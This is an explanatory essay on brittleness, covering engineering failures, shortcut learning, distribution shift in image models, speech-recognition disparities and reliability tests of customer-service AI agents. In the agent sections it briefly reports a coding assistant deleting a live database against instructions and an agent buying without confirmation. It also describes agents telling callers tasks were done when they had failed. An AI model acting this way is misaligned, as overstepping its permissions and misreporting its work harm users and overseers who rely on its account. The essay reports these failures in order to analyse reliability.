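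The UK failure looks like a better candidate for formal proof, since the code departed from what the design guide described. A proof could have revealed the gap, but only if somebody had first turned the guide into precise requirements. NATS says that many of the guide's steps never became separate formal requirements. The formal requirement was that the software should work out the UK part of a route from its entry and exit points. To prove that the software met even this requirement, engineers would have had to define an exit point, and they might then have noticed that a name wasn't enough to identify one.

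Stating *A* and *S* precisely may therefore be worth as much as the proof. The Ariane Board recommended that engineers identify every implicit assumption in the flight software and check it against the limits of the equipment. It also said that declaring such limits should be mandatory for any device a mission depends on. A note that the unit worked only up to a certain horizontal velocity would have given engineers a number to compare with Ariane 5's trajectory. But people can write down only the assumptions they notice, and no proof will find the others.

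The Board also objected to the project's view that software should count as correct until someone shows it is faulty. It preferred to treat software as faulty until the best available methods demonstrate otherwise.

Even a rule for handling errors depends on assumptions. Shutting down was defensible in the UK, where controllers could work from stored and manually entered data while flights waited on the ground, and nobody reported a safety incident as a direct result. The same response led to the loss of Ariane 5 because the unit could not recalculate the rocket's orientation after a restart. The Board wanted sensors to keep sending their best estimate. That would suit a rocket that needs some guidance at every moment, but it could be dangerous for a controller who cannot tell an estimate from a measurement.

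### Expert systems and Cyc

Brittleness became a standard complaint in AI through rule-based expert systems. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) called it one of the two main limitations on building large software, along with the labour required. They quoted John McCarthy, a founder of AI, who wrote in 1983 that expert systems often performed impressively in their specialities but were "brittle" because they lacked common sense. He meant that they were difficult to expand beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually did not recognise their own limitations.

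The second of these marks makes a system literal-minded in Dekker and Woods's sense, and it helps explain why performance falls so suddenly. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, observed that practical expert systems stated their knowledge explicitly but often didn't specify its limits. The medical program Mycin, for example, had rules linking symptoms to diseases but no model of how a disease causes symptoms, so it had nothing more basic to reason from when a patient didn't fit the rules.

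Expert systems were fairly flexible by the standards of their time, which somewhat qualifies McCarthy's other mark of brittleness, the difficulty of expansion. The expert system R1, later called XCON, checked customers' orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation and worked out how to fit the parts of each computer together. By 1986 it was configuring over 97 percent of orders for one family of machines, and it had been extended to a more complicated family and to new tasks such as laying out cables. Three earlier attempts with conventional programming had failed, partly because their code was hard to understand and change.

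That flexibility took more than 50 person-years of work, as R1 grew from about 700 rules to about 3,500. Of the 2,500 added rules that Bobrow and colleagues classify by purpose, about half extended the system to new machines or new tasks. Nearly all of the rest refined how it did its existing job. Although experts had supplied the original rules, the system needed well over a thousand more to do that job properly. A group of staff provided what Woods calls extensibility, which the program lacked, by tracking its mistakes and making a named person responsible for correcting each type.

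Lenat and colleagues wanted to put more of that ability into the software. They observed that when specialist knowledge fails, people fall back on more general knowledge, and then on analogies with other fields. A doctor who has run out of ideas might think of an infection as an invading army and try to contain it. The Cyc project, based at a research consortium in Austin, Texas, set out to give programs the same resources. Over ten years, its staff would write down a huge number of facts and methods of reasoning, including things so obvious that no encyclopedia mentions them, such as that an object can't be in two places at once.

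Cyc's developers expected the work to get easier as the store of facts grew, because a new fact would usually resemble an old one that staff could copy and edit. But even a simple fact could be complicated to enter. They found six possible meanings in the statement that grebes, a kind of water bird, have small wings. It could mean that the wings are short compared with a metre stick, or with those of other water birds. The intended meaning was that a grebe's wings are smaller relative to its body than a typical water bird's. A human reader barely notices the choice, but Cyc's staff had to give each meaning its own formal representation.

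Analogies also needed limits. Lenat and colleagues pointed out that juries and doughnuts both come in twelves, a similarity that is rarely useful. They wrote more rules about when an analogy was worth looking for and how far to extend it, but those rules could also contain unstated assumptions.

Cyc continued for decades past its planned ten years. Lenat worked on it at Cycorp until his death in 2023, and the knowledge base had some specialist commercial uses, but it did not become the general store of common sense that would stop other programs from being brittle. Cyc may never have held enough common sense, or reasoned with it well enough, to be a fair test of whether common sense would cure brittleness. By 2023, most AI researchers had given up on writing the knowledge down and were training programs to learn it from examples.

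## Why learned models fail on unfamiliar inputs

Training replaces hand-written rules with a formula, called a model, that a computer fits to examples. To build a model that names the animal in a photograph, engineers collect photographs and label each with the right answer. The model contains millions of adjustable numbers. A training program runs the photographs through the model, measures the error in its answers, and adjusts each number slightly to reduce the average error. After many rounds, the model gets most of the examples right.

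Engineers then test the model on held-out data, examples they set aside at random before training. This catches a model that has only memorised its training examples. A score on 10,000 held-out photographs is also precise, usually within a percentage point of what the model would get on unlimited photographs from the same source. But held-out accuracy is a kind of reliability, because it predicts performance only under the conditions in which the data was collected, and often nobody has written those conditions down.

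A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. For example, a hospital may buy a scanner that produces darker images, while the signs of disease stay the same. A cue that used to correlate with the right answer may also stop doing so.

### Learning the wrong cue

Suppose a model has to tell cows from camels, and its training photographs contain equal numbers of each. An animal's shape identifies it correctly 90 percent of the time. The background identifies it correctly 95 percent of the time, because most of the cows are on grass and most of the camels are on sand. If the model learns to use only the background, it scores 95 percent on the training photographs and about the same on held-out ones. If a zoo then uses the model where both animals stand on concrete, the background is uninformative and the model is right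 only 50 percent of the time. A rule based on shape would still be right 90 percent of the time.

Using both cues would not have helped. If their errors are independent, the cues disagree on 140 of every 1,000 training photographs. The background is right in 95 of those and the shape in 45, so the most accurate rule always follows the background and ignores shape. Testing on the held-out photographs can't reveal the problem, because they have the same backgrounds. The background rule also has higher average accuracy overall as long as fewer than one photograph in nine comes from the zoo.

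*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a simulation of this kind, with colour in place of background. When colour matched the right answer in 98 percent of the training examples, the model's training accuracy was close to 99 percent. When the link was reversed, so that colour nearly always matched the wrong answer, accuracy fell to 14 percent. The accuracy of a rule that used only shape stayed near 85 percent throughout.

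The effect is milder in real photographs. In an experiment with buses and trucks, *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) reports that a stronger colour bias raised accuracy on trucks by 4.2 percent when the test photographs had the same bias, but lowered the score for trucks by 21 percent on unbiased photographs.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use the term "shortcut learning" for a model's reliance on a cue that merely accompanies the right answer. Their paper, *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describes a model that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and used how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions. Animals also learn shortcuts. Rats that seemed to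 find their way through a maze by the colour of its walls were using the smell of the paint.

A bigger dataset doesn't necessarily remove a shortcut. Cows spend most of their time on grass, so most of a million additional cow photographs would also show grass. Geirhos and colleagues found that even very large datasets usually contain many such cues.

### Rebuilt, corrupted and rotated photographs

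Much of the early evidence on how models handle shifts in their inputs comes from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories that became the standard test of image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and paid online workers to check the labels under similar instructions. The best model's accuracy fell from 83 percent on the original test set to 72 percent on the new one. Models from across a decade of research generally lost between 11 and 14 percentage points.

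The newer models gained about 1.1 points on the new test photographs for every point they gained on the old ones, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. This counts against the suspicion that researchers had spent years tuning their models to the old photographs, because the newer models should then have gained less on the new ones.

Recht and colleagues concluded that their photographs were slightly harder to classify than the originals. When they used only the photographs that the most workers had matched to the label, average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original set instead of 12 points lower. But they couldn't say what made a photograph hard. Workers agreed about as often on the main new set as on the original, so differences in agreement can't explain the whole gap. A loss of 11 points is worrying, even though it is not a collapse, because it followed a change nobody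 had intended to make.

In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as snow, motion blur and pixelation, to ImageNet's test photographs at five levels of severity. The results roughly show how performance changes as the corruption gets worse, but the main score averages over the five levels, so it doesn't show how steeply performance falls.

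Hendrycks and Dietterich compared AlexNet, a network from 2012, with the later ResNet-50. ResNet-50 made 55 percent as many errors as AlexNet on clean photographs and, on average, 77 percent as many on corrupted ones. But they found almost no improvement in how much accuracy a network lost when the photographs were corrupted. They also cite earlier experiments in which training on one type of blur didn't prepare a network for others.

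The largest failures came from rotating objects. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered realistic 3D models of 30 familiar objects, including a school bus and a fire truck, against a plain background. From ordinary angles, the widely used Inception-v3 network named 83 percent correctly. When they placed each object at random positions and angles, the network was right in 3.09 percent of the images for the median object. A rotation of about 8 to 10 degrees could change a right answer to a wrong one.

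That 3 percent overstates the problem somewhat. Random placement puts some objects far from the camera and therefore makes them tiny, and Alcorn and colleagues' main figures don't include how many of the same images people would recognise. But they also found photographs of real vehicles in unusual positions that the network misidentified. Adding odd poses to the training data didn't help much with new objects of the same type.

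### Equal in testing, different in use

The cow-and-camel model relied on the background because the background was the more accurate cue in training. Sometimes two cues are equally accurate in training. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left of the picture and the moons in the other two corners, so the network could use either position or shape. It learned to use position, and it did no better than guessing when the researchers moved the shapes around.

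In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues study underspecification, in which training can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently on other data. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on the same photographs by the same method, changing only the random seed, which sets chance details such as the model's starting point.

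The copies averaged 75.9 percent accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated photographs from Hendrycks and Dietterich's set, they averaged 19.7 percent, and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs did not usefully predict its accuracy on the corrupted ones.

D'Amour and colleagues repeated the test with a larger model that had first been trained on a much bigger collection of images. On photographs with very low contrast, it averaged 46 percent, compared with 9 percent for the smaller model. Its copies again scored nearly the same on ordinary photographs, but they varied more on the low-contrast ones, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points compared with 0.8 for the smaller model. On pixelated photographs, the larger model also had the better average, and its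 copies varied less than the smaller model's, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points compared with 2.4.

The same pattern appeared in ten models that look for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The models differed more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set. In BERT, an early language model, the random seed affected how much the trained model relied on gender stereotypes when it compared sentences. A company that retrains its model every month could therefore get the same test score each time but a system that behaves noticeably differently in unfamiliar conditions.

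Underspecification is in one way easier to fix than a shortcut that improves accuracy in training. If some of the equally accurate models also stay accurate when the inputs shift, engineers can look for those without giving up ordinary performance. However, they need a test that distinguishes these models from the rest, which requires guessing what kind of shift will occur.

### Confident wrong answers

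Image classifiers usually attach a confidence to each answer. The model computes a score *z* for every category and converts the scores into percentages:

confidence in category *i* = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The confidence percentages always add up to 100, even if the picture belongs in none of the categories. With two categories, if one scores 5 points higher than the other, the formula gives it a confidence of 99.3 percent. The formula doesn't measure how much the picture resembles the training examples.

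In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune showed that image classifiers can be highly confident about meaningless images. They generated images, altered them at random, kept those that raised a network's confidence, and repeated the process. A network that read handwritten digits soon classified static as particular digits with 99.99 percent confidence. Static was less effective against an ImageNet network, but some static images still reached at least 99 percent confidence for 45 of the 1,000 categories.

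Images made of regular patterns were better at fooling the network. It labelled one image a starfish that had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water but no recognisable animal. Nguyen and colleagues then retrained the digit network to put such images in a separate category. New searches still found images that fooled it, even after many rounds of retraining.

These images came from a deliberate search, so they can't be used to estimate how often a classifier is confidently wrong in ordinary use. On Alcorn and colleagues' random poses, the network's typical confidence was 0.41 when right and 0.21 when wrong, so low confidence was a weak sign of error.

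Errors made with high confidence are more likely to be missed, because people use confidence to decide which answers to check. Suppose a clinic sends a doctor every scan on which its program is less than 90 percent confident. The program gets 50 of 1,000 scans wrong, but it has low confidence on 45 of those, so the doctor reviews them and only 5 errors go unchecked. If a new scanner leaves the accuracy unchanged but raises the program's confidence above 90 percent on all 50 errors, all 50 go unchecked.

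The clinic would have set its 90 percent threshold using familiar scans, and the threshold may not suit new ones. D'Amour and colleagues compared two of their retinal models. On the four familiar camera types, confidence matched accuracy about equally well in both models, but on the fifth type, the match differed clearly between them. Engineers have also built separate detectors for unfamiliar inputs, but these face a similar difficulty.

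Adversarial examples are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model fail. Hendrycks and Dietterich measure average performance over common corruptions, whereas an attacker looks for the worst result that a small change can produce. Both kinds of test expose a model's reliance on cues that people ignore, and they can overlap. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) places Alcorn and colleagues' odd poses on the border between them. But protection against one doesn't guarantee protection against the other. Recht and colleagues found that a model trained to resist adversarial changes lost about as much accuracy on new photographs as an ordinary model with the same score. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) reports that hardened versions of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, can be even more vulnerable to naturally difficult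 images.

### What broader training has changed

Common corruptions are much less of a problem for the strongest current models. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) found in *LAION-C* that scores on Hendrycks and Dietterich's corrupted photographs were levelling off near the maximum. Models now learn from hundreds of millions of web images, many of them blurred, noisy or badly compressed. A high score may therefore show only that the training data included similar images.

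*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) tested that explanation on drawings and other artistic renditions, which CLIP had handled well. When the study trained CLIP only on natural photographs, it did much worse on the renditions, so its earlier success had depended on having such pictures in its training data. CLIP is still useful for searching a collection of drawings, but its success there doesn't show how it will handle a kind of image that is missing from the web.

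Li and colleagues therefore invented six distortions that ordinary web images are unlikely to contain. One rebuilds a picture as a mosaic of smaller pictures, and another cuts it into bent vertical strips. They tested 58 vision models, plus GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models from 2024 that newer ones have since replaced. Scores were much lower and more varied than on the old corruptions, partly because the researchers had set the highest level of each distortion so that either people or a standard model could only guess.

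The best models matched or beat the best of 19 people tested in a laboratory. In earlier studies of this kind, people had usually done better. The current models' difficulty with the new distortions therefore does not necessarily mean that they are more brittle than people.

Some models have also become better at recognizing objects in unusual poses. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) showed people and models rendered objects and asked them to choose between two names for each. On the rotated objects, people scored 98.9 percent and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7 percent. The best of the models built only for vision scored 70.1 percent, where guessing would score 50, and the versions of GPT-4 and Claude available at the time also did much worse than on upright objects. These scores aren't comparable with those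 from Alcorn and colleagues' test, which was far harder because models had to choose among 1,000 names.

A model may recognise a rotated object but be unable to tell how far the object has turned. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) tested this with photographs of products on a turntable. GPT-5.4 scored 97.9 on one of the ten reported measures but below 60 on eight others. The results show a gap in ability but don't establish that a distribution shift caused it.

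*Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) describes a clearer case of a missing example. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, often consists of a vision model and a language model joined by an adapter. In the experiment, the vision model and the language model had each already learned certain concepts, such as zebras, but the image-and-text pairs used to train the adapter left those concepts out. The combined model then failed to recognise them. A commercial model's training data will include zebras, but it may lack image-and-text pairs for rarer concepts, and testing the vision and language models separately wouldn't reveal the problem.

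*From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a survey of vision-language models, warns that models that score well on everyday photographs may perform much worse on medical images, charts or screenshots. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) describes reliance on misleading cues, including cues in rare words and medical records, as common across tests of machine learning.

Training on examples of misleading cues can reduce a model's reliance on shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports that two vision-language models, after extra training on varied examples of such cues, did better on types of cue they had not been trained on. But they also did worse on ordinary images, possibly because shortcuts had been helping them there.

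The BERT experiment shows that identical training can produce language models that rely on different shortcuts, but BERT is tiny by current standards, so the experiment doesn't show how often today's chatbots fail for this reason. Tests of whether AI agents act consistently when a customer rewords a request give more direct evidence of how these models behave in use.

### Accuracy as a guide to performance under shift

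A model that is more accurate than another on data like its training data is usually also more accurate when the data change. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found a strong correlation between the two kinds of accuracy across many models and types of data, including satellite images and wildlife photographs. The correlation was weaker for some artificial corruptions and for images of tissue samples.

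D'Amour and colleagues found that ordinary accuracy barely predicted how their copies would handle corrupted photographs. This seems to conflict with Miller and colleagues' finding, but Miller and colleagues compared models of very different quality, while D'Amour and colleagues' copies had almost identical ordinary scores. A buyer can expect a model that scores 90 percent on the ordinary test to do better on unfamiliar images than one that scores 70, but the test is little help in choosing between models that score 90.1 and 90.0.

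As models have improved overall, they have continued to improve on older tests of distribution shift, at least where the training data may now include similar images. *DINOv3* (2025), which presents a vision model trained without human labels, reports a 13 percent gain over its predecessor on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in deliberately difficult arrangements. It also reports the best results on corrupted images among the models compared.

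Models that are similarly accurate on familiar inputs can perform differently on unfamiliar ones. *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Long-Horizon Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared pairs of models whose accuracy differed by no more than 1 percent. In each pair, the model whose reasoning matched the visible evidence more closely lost 4 to 7 percent less accuracy on unfamiliar inputs. This suggests that checking a model's reasoning against the evidence could be a useful extra test, although the study covered only eight models.

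### A wider envelope with a less visible edge

The best case for optimism is that more data and larger models will eventually leave very few inputs unfamiliar. Suppose a model fails on half of all unfamiliar inputs. If those inputs go from 1 in 20 to 1 in 10,000, the failures they cause fall from 1 in 40 to 1 in 20,000, even though the model is no better at handling them. The progress on corrupted photographs and odd poses suggests that broader training does make unfamiliar inputs rarer, and for many uses that would be enough.

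When Ollikka and colleagues showed people the rotated objects for only 40 or 150 milliseconds, human accuracy dropped close to that of the weaker models. But the people and the networks made different mistakes, so experience with one is a poor guide to where the other will fail.

Failures on unfamiliar inputs are harder to find in advance when those inputs are rare. If 1 input in 10,000 is unfamiliar, a random test of 10,000 inputs has about a 37 percent chance of containing none. A perfect score on that test would provide almost no evidence about how the model handles unfamiliar inputs.

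To test a model on unfamiliar inputs, testers first have to know which inputs are unfamiliar to it. In 2019 they could add snow to a photograph and be fairly sure that ImageNet contained little like it. Li and colleagues later had to invent artificial distortions and rely on indirect evidence that these were new, such as lower model scores and a statistical comparison with a huge collection of web images.

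A broadly trained model will probably fail less often than a narrow one. But a hospital using D'Amour and colleagues' retinal models can at least check whether its camera is one of the four types in the training data. A general model trained on web images may well handle the camera better, but the hospital would have no comparable list.

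## Customer-service lines, from telephone menus to AI agents

A telephone menu has what a web-trained model lacks, a complete list of the situations it can handle. The list is usually short enough to print. Suppose a water company runs its whole customer line on this table:

| Where the caller is | Press 1 | Press 2 | Press 9 | Any other key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main menu | Bills | Leaks | Main menu | Main menu |
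| Bills | Hear balance | Pay by card | Main menu | Bills |
| Leaks | Report a leak | Hear repair times | Main menu | Leaks |
| Any of the four services, once finished | Main menu | Main menu | Main menu | Main menu |

Engineers call each place in such a table a state and each move between places a transition. The next state depends only on the current state and the key the caller presses.

Now a woman calls because the company has been billing her for the meter in the flat upstairs. She presses 1 for bills and 1 again for her balance, and a recording reads out the wrong amount. She returns to the main menu and tries the option for leaks, though she has none to report. She presses 0, hoping to reach a person, but the leaks menu starts again. Every key has worked as designed. She could continue indefinitely, because each key leads to another state in the table and no state can change which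 meter belongs to which flat.

The company could have found this dead end before she called. Starting from the main menu, an engineer could list every state reachable with one key press, then with two, and so on until the list stopped growing. Here the list stops at seven states, and none of them is a clerk, so no sequence of keys reaches one. Adding a transition from every state to a clerk would help this caller and anyone else with an unlisted problem, as long as somebody answers. But if the company counts every call that ends without a clerk as resolved, it will record her hanging up as a success and see no reason to add the transition.

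### When the software mishears the caller

Speech recognition lets callers say "bills" instead of pressing 1. The states and transitions stay the same, so this doesn't help the woman with the wrong meter. It may leave other callers worse off, because they can fail to reach an option that is on the list if the software misrecognizes their words.

Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, found that such errors fell very unevenly. They ran recorded interviews with 42 white and 73 Black speakers through commercial systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They took 2,141 snippets from each group, matched by the speaker's age and gender and the snippet's length, and compared each machine transcript with a human expert's:

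word error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

*S*, *D* and *I* are the numbers of words the machine substituted, deleted and inserted, and *N* is the number of words spoken. If a caller says "I want to pay my water bill" and the transcript reads "I want to play my water", the machine has substituted one word and deleted another out of seven, an error rate of 0.29.

The average error rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers, and the gap was proportionally similar in all five systems. On a phone line, the share of transcripts too inaccurate to use probably matters more than the average. If a transcript is unusable when its error rate exceeds 0.5, 23 percent of the Black speakers' snippets were unusable, compared with 1.6 percent of the white speakers'. By that threshold, Black speakers' snippets were about fourteen times as likely to be unusable, though their average error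 rate was less than twice as high.

The systems' vocabularies included between 98 and 99 percent of the words each group used, and the gap was just as large when Black and white speakers said identical phrases. Koenecke and colleagues therefore traced the gap to the acoustic models, which link sounds to words. Errors also increased with the number of features of African American Vernacular English in a person's speech. In Rochester, New York, where the Black speakers used few of these features, the median error rate was 0.20, close to the rates at the two Californian sites where the white speakers lived. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) attributes the disparities mainly to unbalanced training recordings, which would make them a case of distribution shift.

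These were interviews, which are harder to transcribe than a choice between "bills" and "leaks" is to recognise. The systems are also old, but later tests have found gaps between groups too. *This Wasn't Made for Me* describes a comparison of four groups in the Pacific Northwest in which white speakers had the lowest error rates, followed by speakers of African American, Yakama and Chicano English. It also describes a test of several dialects in which women who spoke minority dialects fared worst, whereas Koenecke and colleagues found the highest error rates among Black men.

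Short answers also cause errors. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a review of clinical uses, reports that systems from Google and Amazon got sounds such as "mm-hm" and "uh-uh" wrong over 90 percent of the time. A caller could easily answer "Is that correct?" with one of these sounds. In *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues, 2021), African American users said that repeated recognition errors made them feel like outsiders.

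Many newer voice agents process speech without transcribing it first. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them with simulated callers. When the callers had a range of accents, xAI's agent performed 38 percent worse than it did with clear American speech, while Google's performance hardly changed. The test used synthetic voices and didn't repeat the 2020 comparison, so it can't show whether the racial gap has closed. But it suggests that a company's choice of supplier can determine which callers its agent is able to help.

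### Agents that accept any wording

An AI agent on a service line is a language model with written instructions, usually the company's policies, and a set of tools. Each tool is a function that does one job, such as looking up an account or issuing a refund. The model reads the customer's message, chooses a tool, reads the result, and then replies or chooses another tool. Customers can phrase requests in their own words, which removes the most obvious limit of a telephone menu.

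The woman with the wrong meter could now explain her problem, and the agent would probably understand it. But it could fix the problem only if someone had given it a tool for reassigning meters. Without one, it might transfer her to a clerk, or it might tell her falsely that the problem was fixed. Unlike with a menu that reads its options aloud, a caller can't know which tools an agent has.

Companies may have to pay when an automated answer is wrong, as in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page with the airline's policy, which didn't allow applications after travel.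 Moffatt booked flights for about 1,630 Canadian dollars and applied within a week of the first booking, but the airline refused.

An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used misleading words. The airline still argued that it wasn't liable for information its chatbot gave, an argument the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal found that customers had no reason to check one part of a website against another. It awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

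The ruling is weak evidence about language models, because Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. *A Word of Caution*, a note on the case by the law firm McMillan, makes the same point. A fixed script with one wrong sentence would have misled Moffatt too.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) includes the case among failures of AI agents anyway. Its other examples are a New York City chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice, a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and an OpenAI agent that bought something without the user's confirmation. The paper also describes how Microsoft limited the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot after the chatbot became erratic in long ones. The limit was a crude way to keep the chatbot inside its operating envelope, but Microsoft could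 impose it without first understanding the fault.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that systematic testing could have revealed the weaknesses of the Replit, OpenAI and New York systems before release. They match each failure to measurements that might have warned of it, though picking the right test is much easier after a failure.

### A television in the background

Voice agents do worse than text agents even on a quiet line. Ray and colleagues, most of whom work for the customer-service company Sierra, gave both kinds 278 retail, airline and telecoms tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 completed 85 percent in text. The three voice agents completed 31 to 51 percent with clear speech and no interruptions, and 26 to 38 percent with noise, varied accents and interruptions. Most of the drop came with the switch from text to voice. The harder conditions lowered completion further but didn't cause a collapse.

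Television noise in the background brought voice systems close to collapse in one test. *VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 systems on simulated calls to an electricity company's billing line. They completed 38.7 percent of calls on a clean line, 41.4 percent with street noise, 27.4 percent with café chatter and 8.6 percent with a television on. Some systems treated the broadcast as the caller's speech and answered it, or cancelled their own replies.

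The researchers used the same noise setting for all three backgrounds, so loudness is unlikely to explain the difference. A tester who measured performance at different volumes of street noise might have found almost no change and concluded that background sound was harmless. *Voice Agents under Acoustic Stress* (2026) cites an experiment with a similarly reassuring result, in which noise only modestly affected agents' use of tools.

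Some of the failures came from how the researchers had connected the systems. They left noise reduction off in at least two, and they acknowledge that the vendors might have tuned them better. Grok Voice and OpenAI's GPT-Live performed best on calls with television noise, while nine systems completed fewer than 5 percent of those calls. The researchers work for Veris AI, which built the simulation, and they chose tasks that an earlier agent had found difficult. The completion rates therefore don't predict how often callers to a real electricity company would succeed.

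The systems also did worse on calls with more requests, completing 56.3 percent of calls with two requests, 34.9 percent with three and 23.8 percent with four. If each request succeeded independently 75 percent of the time, the rates would be about 56, 42 and 32 percent. The actual decline is steeper, though the calls with more requests contained different tasks and may have been harder in other ways.

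On 99 percent of calls, the systems followed the rule against using or revealing account details before verifying the caller, but they made the right account changes on only 55 percent. Compliance was high in large part because ordinary fixed software blocked access to the accounts until the caller was verified. An agent that never managed to verify anyone could also comply. Still, a fixed rule works well here because designers can specify exactly what must happen before an agent can access an account.

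In three of the 100 tasks, no system succeeded even once. The customer had an overdue instalment on a payment plan, but the tool that looked up the account reported only overdue bills, so it returned zero. The agents repeated the zero and didn't check the separate tool for payment plans. The first tool's result had a narrower meaning than its name suggested, much as NATS's software gave a waypoint code only one meaning.

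Unlike someone stuck in a telephone menu, who knows to try another way, a caller may not find out that an AI agent has failed. Simulated callers considered their goals met on 2,072 calls, but the agent had failed on 1,122 of them. The callers had heard assurances such as "your payment is recorded" but couldn't see the account.

### Fifteen models and five attempts at each task

A single test score doesn't show whether an agent would succeed if it repeated the task or if the customer phrased the request differently. Rabanser and colleagues tested both with 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4 Turbo, released in early 2024, to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026.

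The agents worked on two sets of tasks. In the first, from τ-bench, an agent serves simulated airline customers and passes if the booking database ends up in the correct state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the original 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26. The second set was 165 questions from GAIA, which require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason in several steps.

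Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions in five ways, with the typos and abbreviations of real users, and ran the tasks again. In further runs they injected faults such as timeouts, and changed formats, such as by writing 14:00 as 2:00 PM or renaming a data field. After each task they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They also used GPT-4o to check records of the agents' actions for broken rules.

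They used these runs to calculate twelve measures, grouped under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and they call the whole set "reliability". They acknowledge that engineers use the word more narrowly, but argue that the engineering definition requires operating conditions that nobody has yet agreed on for AI agents.

| What Rabanser and colleagues measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Same outcome on repeated attempts | Low for all models |
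| Same actions and costs on repeated attempts | Similar actions in varying order; costs vary, especially on GAIA |
| Success despite injected faults | Near the maximum for most models |
| Success despite changed formats | Near the maximum for most models |
| Success with reworded instructions | Varies widely; large drops for several models on GAIA |
| Average confidence matches average success | Clearly better in recent models |
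| Higher confidence on tasks that succeed | Better on τ-bench, little or no progress on GAIA |
| Compliance with rules | Better in recent models; wrong charges and refunds are the commonest violation |
| Severity of violations | Mostly low or moderate |

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years the models span, but the overall reliability score, an average of the first three groups, rose only moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the average because an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and does something catastrophic the other 1 percent would still score highly.

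### How the consistency score works

If an agent succeeds at a task in a fraction *p* of its attempts, its outcome consistency on that task is

(2*p* − 1)²

The agent's overall score is the average over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails. The score is 0.64 at *p* = 0.9 and 0 at *p* = 0.5, where success and failure are equally likely.

Suppose two agents are both 90 percent accurate. The first has a 90 percent chance of succeeding on each attempt at any task. The second always succeeds at nine tasks out of ten and always fails at the tenth. The first scores 0.64 and the second scores 1. If eight customers make the same request, the first agent has a 0.9⁸, or 43 percent, chance of serving them all correctly. The second has a 90 percent chance, because it fails only if the request is one it can't handle. Its owner can also identify the requests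 it can't handle and send them to a clerk.

With only five attempts at each task, the score is too high by an average of 4*p*(1 − *p*)/5, where *p* is the agent's chance of success. An agent that succeeds half the time would average 0.2 instead of 0, and one that succeeds nine times in ten would average about 0.71 instead of 0.64. True consistency may therefore be somewhat lower than the study's already modest figures.

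The score can also fall when an agent improves. If an agent goes from succeeding on 10 percent of its attempts at a task to succeeding on half of them, its score drops from 0.64 to 0, though most users would prefer the change. This may partly explain why smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Slow progress on this measure therefore isn't necessarily bad for customers.

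### Good scores and weak spots

An agent could score well on the fault test without being good at recovering from faults. Rabanser and colleagues set the chance of a fault at 20 percent for each use of a tool, but in their published outline of the procedure, the testing software then retries the operation up to three times, with a 30, 50 and 70 percent chance of recovery. The agent itself would have to handle a fault in only about 2 percent of tool uses, and a task with ten tool uses would have about a 19 percent chance of including such a fault. The researchers also say that their format changes cover only some of the changes that happen in practice.

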